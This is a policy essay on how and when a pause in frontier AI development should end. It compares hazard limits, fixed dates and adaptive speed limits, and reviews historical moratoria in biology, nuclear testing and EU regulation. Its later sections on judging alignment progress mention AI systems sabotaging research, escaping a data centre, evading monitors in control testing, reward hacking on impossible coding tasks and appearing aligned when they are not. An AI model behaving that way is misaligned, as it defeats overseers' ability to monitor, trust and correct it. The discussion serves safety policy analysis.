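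KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of an extremely long halt, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable. Grace compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out for fear of never getting warm again. This is a good answer to the fear that people would lose interest in AI, but it is less convincing if a small group with a veto could prolong the pause after most people wanted it to end. Whether a group could do so depends on how the agreement allocates votes.

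### Fixing the delay or fixing the risk

Gan distinguishes between rules that set how a company divides its computing power and rules that limit the hazard. Suppose a regulator forbids capability research for 12 months and then lets companies return to their usual division of computing power. Later models will arrive on the same dates however well safety research goes, so disappointing results increase the risk. If the regulator limits the hazard instead, disappointing results lengthen the delay.

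The 12-month pause from the previous section, which cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, shows how much this matters. Suppose research turns out to be half or twice as productive as Gan assumed, and the risk at full speed is still 75 per cent. If computing power again stands still during the pause, the same equations give these results:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a 12-month pause | Pause needed to bring the risk to 40% |
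|---|---|---|
| Half of Gan's value | 57% | About 25 months |
| Gan's value | 40% | 12 months |
| Twice Gan's value | 17% | About 6 months |

A pause of fixed length could carry a total risk of anywhere from 17 to 57 per cent, while one with a fixed total risk could last anywhere from six months to two years. A real hazard limit would apply to each month's risk instead of the total, but it involves the same trade-off between a predictable length and a predictable risk.

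Gan compares this to a 1974 result by the economist Martin Weitzman. A government can tax pollution, which fixes its price but leaves the amount uncertain, or limit the amount, which leaves the cost of cutting back uncertain. The better choice depends on which error gets worse faster. If a rival would overtake the leader after a year, a thirteenth month of pausing could do great harm, which favours a fixed length. If slightly too much capability could mean permanently losing control of AI, fixing the risk is better. People who believe both claims will want to limit both the length of the pause and the risk.

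The hazard limit follows from Gan's equation. If *c* is the most hazard the regulator allows per month, the fastest permitted speed is

speed = [*c* × e^S − h(F)] / k(F)

As before, h(F) is the state hazard, k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability, and S the stock of safety knowledge. Operating the existing AI uses up part of the risk allowance, and only the rest is available for progress. More safety knowledge increases the amount available. When none is left, development has to stop, and it may resume when S has grown enough, without anyone having to set a date.

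The formula can also give a negative speed, which means that the hazard from the existing AI (the state hazard) exceeds the limit by itself, so stopping development is not enough. Gan's limit is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies. Full-speed development would exceed the industry limit from month 13. By month 18, the state hazard alone would be 0.60, about 12 times that limit. A hazard limit therefore has to take effect before AI becomes too dangerous to keep running.

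A regulator might want to promise both that the hazard will stay below this limit and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late. The necessary research takes some minimum time, so no rule can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. Even a schedule fixed in advance does almost as well as any rule could, meeting both limits as long as productivity is at least 69 per cent of Gan's value. Under this schedule, the developer uses all its computers for safety research for 12 months, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research.

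The drawback of the fixed schedule is that even when research goes well, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the service's value over five years. If the regulator knew that productivity was as high as Gan assumes, the lower-loss policy from the previous section would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent. In this example, evidence about productivity mostly reduces customers' losses, because the fixed schedule already achieves most of the possible safety gains.

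*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds some further support for fixed rules. It tests rules that give safety research a constant share of computing power, and finds that committing to one before anyone knows how productive the research will be does little harm. The exception is when safety work also makes AI more capable, which it often does, since a model that follows instructions reliably is also more useful.

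### The AI Futures Project's four options

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues describe four ways for the US government to slow its own AI companies. They suggest that the government start with the simplest and move to the others as it gets better at enforcing them, choosing only one of the two middle options.

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models, including those they haven't released. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve customers. The pause is a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.
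- **Minimum shares of computing power.** At least 70 per cent might go to customers and 25 per cent to safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for everything else. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would instead have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. The government would measure AI capabilities and adjust the minimums.
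- **A lag on the models used for research.** Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This slows progress and also postpones the time when AI could sabotage the research or align the next model to itself.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors estimate the danger from each company, and the government caps it, for example at 1 per cent existential risk per company per month.

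According to the paper, the risk limit would be best if the government ran it well. Companies could move faster when they had strong evidence of safety, and they would have a reason to agree among themselves to use safer methods, even ones that were ten times less efficient. But risk estimates are subjective, so the limit is also more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

If three companies each used their full allowance under the example cap, the chance of catastrophe would be about 30 per cent over one year and 84 per cent over five. A pause as long as Plan A's would need a much lower cap.

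By November, Westover was arguing on the project's blog against relying on such judgments for now. He would start with simpler measures, such as a six-month lag, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. These measures also need inspection. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify each one by whether it advances capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent audit. They admit that many jobs are borderline. Still, checking what a chip was doing is probably easier than estimating the chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe.

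### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, makes the best theoretical case for adjusting the pace. In their model, a firm is scaling up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad for society, and it can't undo any step. The firm learns by scaling up and seeing what happens, and also by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear.

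The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more eager to proceed than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator can tax or forbid any course of development, but doesn't know exactly how the firm learns or how eager it is to proceed.

An adaptive speed limit sets a ceiling on the technology at each date and leaves the firm free to choose any level up to it. The ceiling is the level the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology, given what it knows at the time. The ceiling rises after good news and can stay where it is for as long as necessary after bad news. A pause is a period in which the ceiling doesn't move.

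Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy has the best worst-case guarantee. A policy's guarantee is the expected result for society if the firm has the knowledge and motives that make that result worst. A policy that gives society between 4 and 6 points, depending on the firm, has a better guarantee than one that gives between 2 and 10, even though the second might turn out better.

No policy can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by controlling the technology directly, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The proof then shows that the speed limit always achieves at least that much. If the firm goes as fast as the limit allows, it does what the regulator would have done. If it goes slower, it must have a reason to hold back, such as bad news or the hope of learning more. That reason is also good enough for society, because the firm is more eager than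 society to proceed.

They also prove that no other policy with this guarantee is time-consistent. A time-consistent policy is one that the regulator never has a reason to replace later. This result weakens the argument that dates are credible. If a government promises to end a pause in January and receives alarming evidence in December, it will want to break its promise, and companies and rivals can foresee that. A date is most credible when a treaty makes it hard to change, but then it is also hard to change for good reasons.

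Both results still hold when safety measures can turn a bad technology into a good one over time, as people hope alignment research will do. But the guarantee only covers uncertainty about the firm. It takes the regulator's initial beliefs about the technology as given, so a regulator who starts out too optimistic will set the ceiling too high. The model also has only one firm, with no foreign rival, and the firm can't break the rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They thought in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, partly because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm.

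### Calendar length and effective delay

Any rule set in days or months must also account for how much development continues in the meantime. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) test the waiting periods that Amodei proposed for the whole industry and adopted at Anthropic. They use the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, a simulation in which better AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. In their version, a company must wait before using each new frontier model for its own research.

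A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because slower research also delays each later model. Even the 60-day wait adds only about four months, because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

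The AI Futures Project gets similar results from its own modelling, which assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland calls these assumptions generous. The figures below are medians, with a lot of uncertainty around them:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
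| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Pausing only part of the work achieves much less. Lifland estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, or perhaps slightly more. Limiting computing power has a larger effect. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability work at 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration of AI research by about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a deployment lag, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more effect in the long run.

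These estimates depend heavily on how fast AI would otherwise progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to fully automate AI research in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, modifies their model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a promising research result has real value. That change alone moves human-level AI from June 2027 to February 2029. A waiting period might have a different effect on this slower path, so Gould and Bostock's 126 days is a result for one fast scenario.

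When the clock starts also matters. annawang would start it when the company gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, so that the company can't test one version and use another. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would start it at public release and require 90 days of public use before the model could help build its successor. A company that had kept a model secret for a year would still have to wait the full 90 days after releasing it.

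## How earlier moratoria ended

Scientists and governments that halted risky work in the past usually announced at the start how long the halt would last or what would end it. The table covers four moratoria and one delay to a law. It leaves out the six-month pause that was proposed in the 2023 open letter but never began.

| Case | Announced length | Actual length | Condition for ending | Who decided | What ended it |
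|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | None | About 7 months | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Scientists at a conference | Agreement on safety rules |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012–13 | 60 days | 12 months | At first none; later, clear safety conditions from governments | The researchers who had paused | Their own letter |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Under 12 months | 38 months | A new federal policy | The US government | The new policy |
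| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | One year, renewable | 34 months | For renewal, working inspections and progress on disarmament | Each government for itself | Soviet tests |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | Until standards were ready, with a latest date | 12 or 16 months, still running | None in the final law | European Parliament and Council | Fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 |

In none of these cases did people resume because they had measured the danger and found it low enough.

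### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain could escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

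The letter that called for the recombinant DNA moratorium set no end date and worded the condition for resuming in two ways. The first version required scientists to wait until the hazards had been "better evaluated" or until someone had found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The version in the last sentence required only "attempts" at evaluation and "some resolution" of the open questions. Anyone who wanted to resume could have claimed to meet the second version within weeks. The vagueness did little harm, probably because the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave people something definite to wait for. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

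About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* called evaluating the hazards "extremely difficult" and listed basic questions that nobody had yet answered, such as whether the altered DNA would help or hinder the survival of whatever carried it. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should still go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, researchers had to wear lab coats and not eat in the laboratory. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks and showered on the way out.

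Work with animal viruses could resume in fairly secure laboratories, using bacteria that grew poorly outside the lab. Other experiments stayed off limits, including those with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Rules replaced the moratorium, and the participants expected to loosen or tighten them as they learned more. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in July 1976, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

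The reassuring evidence came after the moratorium, from doing the work under precautions. An AI pause could end similarly, with a small, heavily guarded increase in capability, but only if people could contain the result of a mistake. Alexander expects containment to fail against superintelligence, so this approach would suit small increases better than one large one.

### H5N1 and the 60 days that became a year

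In late 2011 a dispute broke out over two research teams that had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread readily among ferrets. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, acknowledged they were worried that governments would step in. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had sponsored both studies, said researchers were also concerned about an open-ended moratorium. He thought 60 days was a reasonable start, after which they would revisit the question. Michael Osterholm, who sat on the US government's biosecurity advisory board, called it "overambitious" to expect an international plan that soon.

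Osterholm was right. Four weeks later, participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had fully clarified the safety conditions for the research, and the researchers agreed. Ending the pause now depended on decisions by several governments, and none of those governments had a deadline.

In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, who had organised the pause, argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait until every country had decided on its rules for the research. Dutch advisers had already found the existing laboratory conditions adequate, and Canada had required its strictest level of containment, while the United States was still reviewing its rules. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013. In *Transmission Studies Resume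 for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) wrote that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They asked scientists to keep waiting in countries that had not decided, and anywhere that the work had US funding. Fouchier could therefore restart part of his research within weeks, but Kawaoka, who led the other team, could not.

The people who wanted to resume the H5N1 research also judged whether they had done enough to resume it. In CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), the molecular biologist Richard Ebright calls the decision to resume "premature and irresponsible", because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. According to an editorial in *Nature*, such an assessment was still missing, though the year had brought better explanations of the safety measures and closer scrutiny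 of the claimed benefits.

Both disputed studies appeared in full during the pause, so people could still learn how to repeat the old experiments while new ones were stopped. An AI pause that banned large training runs but let researchers publish better algorithms would leave a similar gap.

### Waiting for a policy

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might evolve in nature. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on such research, which was an easy condition to check. Officials allowed six months for expert advice and three for writing the policy, and hoped to finish within a year.

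The recommendations took about 20 months and the policy another 18. The advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and finished its recommendations in June 2016, according to CIDRAP News' *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The White House issued guidance to departments in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services took another 11 months to produce a six-page framework. NIH lifted the pause the day the framework came out, with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

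The government was under little pressure to end the pause quickly. NIH had at first identified only 18 projects that the pause might affect, and agency heads could exempt urgently needed research, according to a government FAQ (U.S. Government, 2014). NIH also kept funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout the pause, its director Francis Collins said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

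Meeting the condition did not show that the research was safe, or even that the new policy worked. Tom Inglesby, who ran a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, would have liked to see the framework in operation before the pause ended. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch noticed that one of its eight tests, which required applicants to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well, might exclude almost nothing. If the question was whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread among ferrets, only a dangerous experiment could answer it, so the application would always pass this test. An AI pause that ended as soon as a regulator was operating would be open to both complaints.

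The US government repeated much of this process a few years later. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the existing oversight policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order suspended the most dangerous federally funded work in the meantime. The White House missed the deadline (Reason, 2025) and released the new policy 449 days after the order, based on the date in NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). This time the suspension became a lasting ban on federal funding. According to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance".

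The 60 days planned for H5N1 were too short by a factor of about six, the year for gain-of-function funding by about three, and the 120 days for its replacement policy by about four. These are only three cases from one small area of science, so the factors are no guide to an AI pause. The reason for the delays may still apply, though. The planners allowed time for meetings and writing documents, but much of the extra time went on waiting for governments to decide.

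### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 without a signed agreement, as they began talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year, then renew the suspension a year at a time if an inspection system was working and disarmament was making progress.

Neither condition was met, but the moratorium went on. Eisenhower extended it to the end of 1959, then declared the United States free to test again and promised only to give notice first. The Soviet government had said it would not test unless the Western powers did. For the next 20 months the moratorium had no end date, no inspectors and no legal force, but all three countries kept to it.

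The nuclear testing moratorium collapsed within two days. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It blamed rising tension and tests by France, which had never joined the moratorium. The first Soviet explosion came on 1 September, and on 30 October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history, of about 50 megatons. President Kennedy later said that the Soviets had carried out more than 40 tests in two months, after preparing in secret for many months. The United States carried out an underground test two weeks after the first Soviet one, but did not begin a series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. Kennedy declared that his country would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

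In July 1961, a review of compliance with the nuclear testing moratorium would have found almost three years without a violation. Signs of preparation, such as work at the test sites, would have been the useful evidence. For an AI pause, the equivalent might be a country assembling chips and designing a training run that the agreement forbids.

Within two years of the collapse, in August 1963, the three countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it had no end date. It left out underground tests, which are harder to detect from abroad, so the countries no longer had to settle their long dispute over inspections.

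### The EU chooses dates over a condition

The last case is a delay to AI regulation, while development continued. It is relevant because lawmakers considered both a condition and a fixed date for ending the delay, and chose the date. The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into products such as medical devices a year later. But the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, as the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledge.

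The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to start applying the rules when the standards were ready. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would issue a decision confirming that adequate standards or other guidance existed. The rules would apply to stand-alone systems six months after that decision and to AI in products after 12 months. If the Commission never issued a decision, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

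The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both rejected the condition, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. They kept the two latest dates as fixed deadlines, which the Council confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the new law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

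Companies now know when the rules will start, but the EU gave up the chance of an earlier start. If the Commission had found the standards ready on 1 January 2027, its proposal would have applied the rules to stand-alone systems on 1 July, five months before the date lawmakers chose. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the result is the same under either version. Lawmakers could also move the new dates, as they did the old ones.

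A delay is also of limited use if people don't fix the problem that caused it. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the EU's high-risk rules excessive and had hoped that lawmakers would cut them back. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU has only given itself more time.

### How far the comparison goes

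The biology moratoria involved small groups who depended on a few public funders. Thirty-nine people could announce the H5N1 pause. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA work, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. Large AI companies raise their own money, so a government would need laws and inspectors to hold them to a pause.

The biologists also had little to sell. At Asilomar they noted that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet, and the seven-month wait delayed some of their research but no company's main product. A pause at human-level AI would hold back products that companies have already spent heavily to develop. A long overrun would therefore probably be less likely than it was in biology, and an early end more likely.

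Nuclear testing is a closer parallel to AI because of the rivalry between states and the stakes involved. The three-year halt in testing is some evidence that rivals can restrain themselves without inspections, at least for a while. But countries could detect large atmospheric explosions from far away, and they have no comparable way to detect a training run inside a foreign data centre.

None of these technologies could speed up its own development, but human-level AI could. It could help with the work done during a pause, including risk assessments like the one that occupied the gain-of-function advisers for so long. It could also help anyone who broke the agreement. The Soviet Union gained several months on the United States in the autumn of 1961. A country that broke an AI pause could use each new model to build the next, so a lead of a few months might keep growing.

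## Judging alignment progress

Before development resumes, people need to know that the next AI systems will be safe, and they can't learn that just by watching how existing ones behave. An AI with no chance of escaping from its data centre may behave well whatever its aims are. A more capable successor with the same aims might have a better chance of escaping and take it.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes safety progress (the ability to develop more capable AI safely) from risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be). Ending a pause at the right time requires both. The pause lasts longer than necessary if researchers solve alignment but can't show it, and ends too soon if they wrongly believe they have solved it.

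*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what the US government should do if it took over AGI development. Two of its priorities would also suit a pause. Leaders should keep assessing whether they are on track to control systems more intelligent than people, and stay able to change course if the evidence suggests that nobody can build such systems safely.

### Plan A's condition

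Under Plan A, the pause at human level ends only when people are very confident that they have solved alignment. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, explained how they might become that confident.

The work begins with control, which means using the monitoring described earlier to stop AI from doing harm even if it tries to. Other AI systems try to get past the monitors, and engineers strengthen the monitors whenever an attempt succeeds. Kokotajlo expects this to work for tasks at human level, because a human expert can still say what the correct behaviour would have been. This process gives confidence only about the kinds of failure that people have thought of and tested.

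Researchers then try to make the AI itself trustworthy. Kokotajlo expects them to find at first that their AI systems are somewhat misaligned, for example sometimes dishonest. One mundane cause is that companies train models on large sets of coding tasks, a few of which are impossible to solve as intended, so a model can earn a reward on them only by cheating. Companies remove such tasks, but in a race this isn't their highest priority.

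More time would also let developers keep designs that are easier to monitor. Current models do much of their reasoning in written text, which people can read. In an alternative design called neuralese, a model would pass its internal representations forward without putting them into words. Kokotajlo supposes that neuralese might be five times as efficient, in which case a company in a race would find it hard to resist.

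With a couple of years and a huge investment, Kokotajlo hopes to reach AI that is honest for reasons researchers understand well enough to write textbooks about. He calls this alignment "non-robust" because nobody could prove that the AI would stay honest in untested situations or design its successor without mistakes. But vast numbers of these systems could work on alignment without trying to sabotage it. They might design a new kind of AI that people can prove safe, or one so trustworthy that people would rely on it to build the next.

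A solution to alignment may not exist, or may take far longer than anyone expects. In that case, Kokotajlo says, "we can just keep extending things". The five years in the scenario are a forecast of how long the research will take. The AI Futures Project describes Plan A's policies as recommendations and their effects as predictions.

Kokotajlo is not very confident in the forecast. He thinks that even a decade would probably be too short for humans working alone, but that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could plausibly finish in a few years. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if Plan A goes ahead.

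According to Kokotajlo, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, expect the plan to fail earlier. They think decision-makers would approve AI designs that only seemed aligned. If that happened, much of the later evidence would come from AI systems that had their own reasons to want the pause to end. The most important judgment might therefore come years before the end of the pause, when people decide which AI to trust with the research.

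### The minimum research time

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, but Gan shows how to calculate a minimum pause length from an assumption about that amount.

The calculation starts with the AI at the end of the path, which has just reached human level. Operating it without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the industry-wide limit of 0.0492. Research therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57. Because *S* units of knowledge multiply the hazard by e^(−S), the amount needed is the natural logarithm of that factor, or about 4.05 units, which halves the hazard almost six times.

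A developer that uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research gains 0.086 units of learning a month. Using all of it provides 20 times as much computing power but only 2.74 times as much learning, for a maximum of 0.236 units a month. The gain is limited because half of the original learning comes from work that needs no dedicated computers, such as studying models already in use, and extra computers bring diminishing returns on the other half. Gaining 4.05 units therefore takes at least 17.2 months, even if the developer reorders the work or slows development.

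If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum doubles. The last column below applies the same equation to the first six months of all-out research:

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's assumption | Minimum research time | Danger left after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 months | 49% |
| 0.57 | 30 months | 45% |
| 0.69 | 25 months | 38% |
| 1 | 17 months | 24% |
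| 2 | 9 months | 6% |

Gan allows 30 months in total, which is 18 months of development at full speed plus the 12 months a rival would need to catch up. If productivity is below 0.57, the safety research takes longer than 30 months, so no rule can meet Gan's limits on both hazard and delay. Even at 0.57, the research would fit only if every computer were used for it throughout, leaving none for development.

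Gan's own schedule, "learn, then replay", is the fixed one described earlier, with a year of pure safety research before development along the usual path. At a productivity of 0.69, the lowest at which the schedule meets both limits, the first year produces 1.96 units of knowledge and the 18 months of development produce another 2.78, for a total of 4.74. The schedule needs more than 4.05 because advancing at full speed doubles the hazard at the end, and offsetting that takes one more halving. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any schedule would work.

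These cases would be hard to tell apart during a real pause. After six months, the danger would have fallen to 45 per cent of its original level if the research could, in theory, only just be finished in time, and to 38 per cent if Gan's schedule would work. No existing test can measure danger precisely enough to detect this difference.

Learning first also works only if early knowledge still protects people from later, stronger AI. If half of that knowledge is out of date by the time AI reaches human level, the schedule fails even at the productivity Gan assumes. Reviewers would therefore need to find out how many safety methods researchers have found and how well those methods carry over from one generation of AI to the next.

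Gan's minimum covers only AI development up to human level. A pause at that level is meant to prepare for superintelligence, and nobody has a good estimate of how dangerous superintelligence would be. At Gan's top speed, each further tenfold increase in danger would take almost ten more months to offset.

### How far research has got and how fast it is going

Faster progress makes each further month of a pause more valuable, but it also reduces the number of months needed. Suppose that after a year, two pauses have each produced 2.8 of the 4.05 units needed. In one, researchers are still gaining 0.236 units a month, so each month removes 21 per cent of the remaining danger and they need about five more months. In the other, progress has slowed to 0.05 units a month, so each month removes only 5 per cent and they need about 25 more.

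Reviewers who looked only at the rate of progress might extend the pause where progress was fast and give up on the one where it was slow. If they looked only at the level reached, they would treat the two alike.

If research stalls almost completely, people could reasonably disagree about whether to lengthen the pause. Some would lengthen it because the next system is still dangerous. Research also tends to come in bursts, so one quiet year doesn't show that the next will be quiet too. A hazard limit lengthens the pause automatically. In Gan's scenario, it delays development by 52 months instead of 12 if research is a quarter as productive as assumed.

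Others would change the research method. If researchers have spent a year testing finished models without understanding what goes on inside them, another year may achieve little, but redesigning the models might work. Kokotajlo expects developers to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and sometimes to restart training with a different architecture. A more controversial change would be to raise the capability ceiling slightly, since a stronger AI might do better research and be more useful to study. But people should first be confident that the small increase is safe, which is harder when safety research has stalled.

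The case for ending the pause is that waiting has drawbacks and, without progress, no benefit. Gan calculates the effect of two AI Futures Project proposals if safety research achieved nothing. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a long lag on the models used for research would raise it by 16.8. In both cases, developers would spend longer operating dangerous AI without learning anything from it.

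This argument depends on the assumption that development will eventually resume. If people were willing to stand still indefinitely, they would have to compare the hazard of staying with the hazard of going on. At the start of Gan's path, standing still adds 0.00235 to the hazard each month, so it would take 49 years to match the hazard of the whole path at full speed. At the end of the path, standing still adds 0.60 each month, so it would take just over two months. Whether a stall is a good reason to move on therefore depends mainly on how safe the existing AI is to keep running.

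### Whether human-level AI can do the research

Hopes for rapid alignment progress at human-level AI, including Kokotajlo's estimate of a "few years", depend on AI doing most of the alignment work. Lifland, from the same group, is more cautious about the near future and calls AI companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous".

Some critics of Plan A doubt that the extra researchers would help much. In their experience, alignment research is held back by a lack of exceptional ideas, not by a lack of anything AI is good at or on course to become good at. They think a billion competent researchers might publish many papers without producing one such idea. If these critics are right, raising AI to human level adds danger and saves little time.

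AI that matched top human experts at virtually all tasks would, by definition, have exceptional ideas too. But people might declare that AI had reached human level because it did well on tasks that are easy to score, when it was still weak at the research that matters most. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but nobody has a similar way to check whether a training method will keep a much stronger AI honest. Human researchers might therefore receive thousands of plausible results and not know which to believe.

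A pause would produce evidence about alignment progress within months. Reviewers could sample alignment results produced by AI, ask independent teams to repeat them, and test whether the methods changed how models behaved. They could also record how long people took to understand each result. If the results were replicated and the methods worked, but progress was limited by how fast people could check them, adding more AI researchers wouldn't speed it up much.

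### Management

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thinks the quality of management could change the pace of safety research more than tenfold and matters much more than the length of the pause. If governments imposed a pause late in development, Kwa would prefer one year under Buck Shlegeris, a specialist in controlling untrusted AI, to three years under the average head of an AI lab.

Kwa's reasoning is that AI will do most of the research, so its speed will depend on how capable an AI people can trust and how well they understand its findings. Managers would have to choose how much risk to take. Kwa imagines three generations of AI, the most capable of which works four times as fast as the least capable but is 25 times as dangerous per year. The last two columns work out what it would take to get through research that would otherwise last 40 years:

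| AI used for research | Speed-up | Existential risk per year | Time needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least capable | 10 times | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
| Middle | 20 times | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
| Most capable | 40 times | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

If the agreement is likely to last, a patient manager would use the least capable AI and take four years. Good managers could also look for improvements that speed up research without making AI harder to trust, such as training data about alignment. They might also handle ambiguous evidence better, without ignoring a warning sign or stopping all work because of it.

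If Kwa is right, slow progress doesn't prove that alignment is hard. If research were a tenth as productive, Gan's minimum of 17 months would become more than 14 years, and replacing the people in charge might save more time than any extension could add. Having several teams work on the same problems under different leadership would be one way to find the cause of slow progress. Management would probably be the cause if one team were far ahead of the others, while the difficulty of the problems would be the likelier cause if every team were stuck.

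Management matters less if alignment needs a discovery that nobody knows how to make. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", the idea that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Kwa's claim is more limited, since Kwa compares two pauses without promising that the better-run one will succeed. Kwa also accepts that it could fail if humans have to do the safety research themselves because AI's results are too hard to verify.

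People who expect any pause of fixed length to end in disaster have a different objection. They value a pause mainly for the years of life it adds, so to them a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause, whoever is in charge.

### Evidence that reviewers could use

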